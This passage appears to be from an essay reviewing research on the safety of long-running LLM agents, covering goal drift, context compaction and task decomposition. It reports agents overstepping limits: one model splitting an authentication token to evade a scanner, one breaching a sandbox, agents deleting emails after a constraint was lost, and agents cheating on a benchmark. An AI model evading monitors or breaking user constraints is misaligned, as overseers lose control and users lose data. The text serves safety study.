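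A model can also have trouble departing from its own earlier behavior. In another test, each model pursued profits for 15 quarters before researchers rewrote the system prompt to demand lower emissions. The context no longer contained the old instruction, only the actions the model had taken under it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. With thinking enabled, Claude usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models did so reliably. Reasoning helped here, as in the running-total task, although it had not been enough for some models that inherited another model's drift.

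These tests do not separate the effect of old text from that of recent text, because an inherited run has misguided actions both far back and in the last few quarters. They also included no version with neutral text of the same length. Drift was higher for most models when the temporary phase lasted 32 quarters instead of 16, but a longer phase adds both more tokens and more examples of the wrong behavior.

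The results also depend on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent's goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, most models recovered from an inherited run, with Qwen3-235B the main exception. Sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, which may have made recovery easier. In both simulations the agent has only two goals to choose from and the right action is fairly clear, so neither can show how often drift occurs in real work.

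For agents that share work, inherited drift matters more than the encouraging result of the pressure test, because a strong model may take over from a cheaper one or continue from an earlier run's record. Testing the model from a clean context would not show how it responds to mistakes it inherits. Menon and colleagues recommend monitoring what is in an agent's context and testing agents on long runs before release.

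Developers have also seen problems with long runs outside simulations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in new ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring limited access. The trading agents would also need whole-trajectory monitoring, because someone who sees only a purchase, and not the system prompt, cannot tell whether the agent is doing its job.

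## Weaker versions of the argument and what they show about safety

According to premise 4, in-distribution behavior is as safe as the behavior developers have tested. But training text contains plenty of bad conduct, and no set of tests covers every kind of situation an agent will meet.

### Familiar conduct can be unsafe

Programmers post scripts that delete too much, paste passwords into public files and explain how to get around security checks. A model that continues such text in the usual way is behaving in-distribution. Later training discourages much of this behavior, but reliably only in situations like the ones developers thought to include.

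Good habits can also cause harm in the wrong place. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) tests skills, which are written procedures that agents look up and reuse. It reports that, across five models and three benchmarks, skills that helped agents with harmless tasks also led them to take forbidden actions when a request was harmful. The effect grew as feedback from harmless tasks refined the skills. The clean-up command in the coding example is also a good habit on most computers, but practice at running it does not teach an agent when to leave a folder alone.

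Actions that each look safe in their immediate context can also add up to a breach of a safety rule, as *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes. Reading an internal document is normally fine, and so is sending an email, but if the document held login credentials, the email may leak them. The email looks safe to a judge who sees only a short window. A judge with the whole record could still stop it, because sending it is no longer safe once the agent has read that document.

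OpenAI describes a case from its internal use of a long-running model. The model tried to recover other systems' private solutions, but a scanner detected an authentication token and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rebuilt it while the program ran, so the scanner never received the token in one piece. Programs often join pieces of text, and each step could pass as ordinary code. In this case, the model stated in its comments that it was getting around the scanner, so anyone who read them could easily recognize what it was doing.

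### The dilemma

If the coding agent depends only on recent text, its steps stay familiar, but the earlier ban on touching "archive" cannot affect what it does. If it depends on the whole history, the ban can protect the folder, but familiar windows no longer guarantee familiar behavior. The local-window argument therefore requires the agent to ignore distant text to be predictable, but also to obey it to be safe.

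The dilemma arises only when something distant matters, which is less common in a task like translation than for agents with standing instructions. These agents often encounter local text that conflicts with their instructions. In another of OpenAI's incidents, the model was instructed to post its results only to Slack, but the documentation of the public benchmark it was working on asked for results on GitHub. The model followed the documentation and spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox that was supposed to block outside access. OpenAI does not say how far back the Slack instruction was, so the model may have retained it but given it too little weight.

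A model could also fall between the two options by using distant text selectively, in ways it learned in training. It would obey the ban but ignore routine test results. The evidence doesn't rule this out, and OpenAI reports some progress toward it. Its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, but a model trained to remember them stayed aligned through longer runs. OpenAI gives no figures, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

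This answer probably describes what developers should aim for, but it changes the reason for confidence. Confidence now depends on the model's familiarity with a relation between an early rule and a late action, separated by a lot of other text. If the rule lies outside the window, inspecting the window cannot show whether training covered that relation. The advocate would have to show that the model learned to follow rules of this kind, at this distance, despite this much competing text. Three weaker versions of the argument are attempts to keep some of the original's simplicity.

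### A window plus a summary

An advocate could say that each step depends on the recent window plus a short summary of the past, and that this combination is familiar. Many agents already work this way, because their scaffolds summarize trajectories that outgrow the context, a practice called context compaction. *RECAP* (2026) makes the combination familiar by training agents with a version that keeps the original task prompt, a summary, and the most recent action with its result. It is harder to ensure that the summary keeps whatever matters later.

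The model has to write the summary before it knows what it will need. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a game in which Alice knows the history and sends Bob one message. Bob then receives a question and has to answer it from the message alone. The paper proves that, for a given set of questions and error rate, the shortest adequate summary is exactly as long as the shortest adequate message in that game.

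For example, a user may have protected any combination of 20 folders, which gives $2^{20}$ possibilities. If two combinations led to the same summary, the agent would have to give the same answer in both cases about a folder that is protected in only one, so one answer would be wrong. An error-free summary therefore needs at least 20 bits. That is very little, but the minimum grows with the number of independent facts. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service 15,000 items and told it that it would later be asked only whether an item was in the set. Its answers were close to random guessing. A Bloom filter, a standard compact record of a set, did substantially better at the same size.

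A ban on one folder takes about a dozen words, so lack of space cannot explain why a summary would omit it. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a case very close to the coding example. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it, "don't act until I tell you to." Once the context exceeded 100,000 tokens, the model compacted it into a summary, and a scripted message told the agent to continue without authorizing any deletions. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

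The summary kept the constraint in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the constraint was missing (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it was kept (8%). When the researchers restated the constraint after compaction, with the same summaries and mailboxes, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The missing constraint therefore explains much of the harm, but not all. Some summaries had also redescribed the task as deleting emails, which may have led the agent to delete them even after the constraint was restated.

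That agent used gpt-oss-120b, an open model well behind the frontier. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on longer work. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93. Models differed widely, with GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitting an average of 2.73 rules and Claude Opus 4.6's omitting 0.51. For the two models with the largest contexts and enough compactions to judge, task scores hardly depended on how often compaction happened, so a developer who watched only the scores would not have noticed the missing rules.

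Salle and colleagues also examined 269 constraints from 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a lost requirement by reading its own files, but an instruction to leave something alone may exist only in the conversation. However, losing a rule does not always cause the violation. In the rebuilding task, cheating began before the first compaction, and an agent that is already breaking a rule may have less reason to write it down.

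Developers can fix much of this. A design like *RECAP*'s, which always keeps the original prompt, would preserve the ban on "archive" but could still lose a ban the user added halfway through. Wang and colleagues extracted constraints into a separate list and attached it to every summary, which preserved over 90% of them in their controlled tests. With a separate list, developers also avoid the risk of losing a rule each time it is copied from one summary to the next.

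The summary version would be wrong about a task if an agent followed a rule when given its full history but broke it in the same situation when given a summary instead. The inbox experiment comes close to showing this for one model and one method of summarizing. Short summaries also fail on some tasks because the answer depends on almost every line of the input. Salle and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a compaction agent using GPT-5 scored 70.5 on a web-research benchmark but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, a task of this kind.

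### Separate contexts for separate subtasks

Developers can also make premise 2 true by giving each subtask its own short context. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this to an extreme with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The 20-disk version takes 1,048,575 moves. A new agent chose each move and could read only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move.

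For each move, the system collected answers from several agents until one answer led by $k$ votes, and discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted. If a single answer is right with probability $p$, its errors are independent and all wrong answers agree, the chance of getting all $s$ moves right is

$$\left(1+\Big(\frac{1-p}{p}\Big)^k\right)^{-s}.$$

At an error rate of 1% per answer, a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of completing all the moves correctly, and a lead of four gives 99%. The researchers used a lead of three with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model with an error rate below 1%, and completed over a million moves without an error. In their preliminary tests, the error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew, as the local-window argument predicts.

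This is the argument's clearest success, and the puzzle suits it perfectly. The researchers supplied the strategy and decided in advance what counted as a step. The position of the disks captures everything from the past that matters for the next move. If the clean-up in the coding example were a separate subtask and its context left out the ban, voting would not help, because none of the voters would see the ban.

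*To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2026) studies state space models, such as Mamba, which compress everything they have read into a memory of fixed size. These models are not limited to a window, but they cannot keep a growing history in full. The paper proves that if the number of possible answers to a task keeps growing as the task gets harder, such a model must eventually fail when it works alone or makes only one tool call. Its final answer depends only on the state of its memory, and there are too few states for all the answers.

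Repeated tool use removes this limit. The researchers prove that, with suitable training data, a simple learner can handle problems of any length if it can keep reading from and writing to an external memory. In the proof, the learner imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer whose next step depends only on its current state and the symbol in front of it. A machine with 100 states and 10 symbols has at most 1,000 pairs of state and symbol, however long it runs. Once training has covered nearly all of these pairs, even a much longer run consists almost entirely of familiar steps, so the local-window argument works in this setting. In an experiment with a similar memory tool, a Mamba model that was trained to add numbers of up to 5 digits added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly.

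The researchers then moved to code. Each codebase consisted of small Python functions in separate files, and each had the same bug. The main function declared a variable that another function needed, but the functions in between did not pass it along. To fix it, an agent had to edit every function on the paths between the two. The researchers collected about 100,000 runs from each of three agents, on codebases of 4 to 16 functions:

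- One program printed all the files and then made all the edits at once.
- Another ran the code, fixed up to three files, and ran it again until the errors were gone.
- A 32-billion-parameter coding model worked interactively, with instructions to fix up to three files at a time.

They trained Mamba and Pythia, a transformer, on these runs. Both models had 1.4 billion parameters and a training context of 8,192 tokens. On small codebases both did well, and Pythia did better when imitating the coding model. On codebases larger than any in training, Mamba stayed much more accurate than Pythia if it had learned from either interactive agent, but it failed if it had learned to make all the edits at once.

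Interaction probably helps because each run of the program shows the next problem. The files hold the progress so far, and the error message puts the relevant part in the recent text. The agent can then repeat a familiar cycle without remembering every edit.

The type of model and its training mattered as well as the locality of the task, so a short view of the text was not enough. In a multiplication task, a transformer with sliding-window attention trained on numbers of up to 10 digits was only 25% accurate at 13 digits, while Mamba was 100% accurate at 1,000 digits.

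The codebase study also leaves out the most important feature of the "archive" case, which is that deleting "archive" would produce no error message until someone needed the records. In the study, the bug was artificial and always the same, and the program itself showed when the fix was incomplete. Malach and colleagues wanted agents to leave unrelated functions alone but did not enforce this, so a run could count as a success even if the agent edited files it had no reason to touch.

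Even one pair of histories can be evidence that a subtask is not independent. If both lead to the same subtask context but require different actions, the context is missing information that the subtask needs. A planner can fix this by copying the ban into the clean-up agent's instructions, but this moves the problem to the planner, which must then use distant text correctly.

### Long structures that training has covered

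According to the remaining version, which does not use windows, long trajectories are familiar because training included long documents and long agent runs. Rohatgi and colleagues' guarantee for whole texts gives this version some theoretical support, since the guarantee applies when training and generated texts have the same source and length.

Developers are moving in this direction. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), which covers the stage between the first round of training and the final tuning, recommends large datasets of tool use to improve agents. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) trains agents through repeated tool calls on everyday tasks, such as placing an order or moving money between accounts. The success rate rose from about 48% to about 55%. As agents learned to check an application's state before answering, the average response grew from 1,000 tokens to over 5,000, which is still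 a fortieth of the length of the coding agent's run.

How developers grade such runs matters for safety. *MCP-Universe RL* scores an agent by querying the application's state at the end, which can penalize damage that no single step reveals, but only if the query covers the damaged part. An evaluator that checked only for free disk space and a passing test would reward the agent for deleting "archive", and training would make that behavior more familiar.

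Familiarity with one kind of long run may also not carry over to another. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (April 2026) found advantages in using coding agents for other work but concluded that they did not yet generalize to complex business workflows. Agents have improved since then, so the finding may be out of date. Even so, the possibility that familiarity doesn't carry over affects what developers should test. OpenAI recommends evaluations that match deployment in the kind and length of trajectories, which is much closer to what premise 4 needs than a collection of familiar windows.

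This version's predictions can be tested. Suppose developers train an agent on runs of up to 200,000 tokens in which users set rules early and sometimes change them. They could then test it on runs of the same length in which a user bans access to a folder named "archive", lifts the ban, and later reimposes the ban. If the agent handles each change correctly in short tests but deletes the folder in the long ones, its training has not made that long structure familiar enough, even if each window looks ordinary.
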